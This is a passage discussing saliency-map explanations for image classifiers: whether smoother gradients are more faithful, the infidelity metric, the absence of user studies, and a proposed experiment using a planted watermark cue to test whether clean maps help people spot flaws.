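The original gradient is correct but nearly useless for predicting how the score changes over a step of this size, while the smoother network's gradient predicts the change in its own score fairly well. In this sense, a cleaner map could give a user more information about its own network. Infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes in the score, would test this directly, preferably with each network's scores put on a common scale. The three measures in the 2022 paper do not include infidelity.

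### Do cleaner maps help people?

Hooker and colleagues remark that people often prefer averaged maps because they look less noisy. That preference is weak evidence that the maps are useful, since people might like the output of an edge detector for the same reason. The 2022 paper by Jha and colleagues has no user study, so its claim that the explanations are better rests on computed scores and example images.

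Gomez and colleagues cite user studies in which maps helped people only slightly. These studies mainly examined whether a map helps at all, and they don't establish whether a clean map helps more than a speckled one.

Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of a useful map. In a photograph of sheep, a network also detected a cow, and their map for "cow" pointed to the one black sheep. To test directly whether clean maps help people find flaws better than speckled ones do, researchers could train networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a small watermark, and show each kind of map to a different group of people. They could then count how many people in each group identify the cue. They could also measure how confident the others are, because a clean map that misses the watermark might convince people that nothing is wrong.
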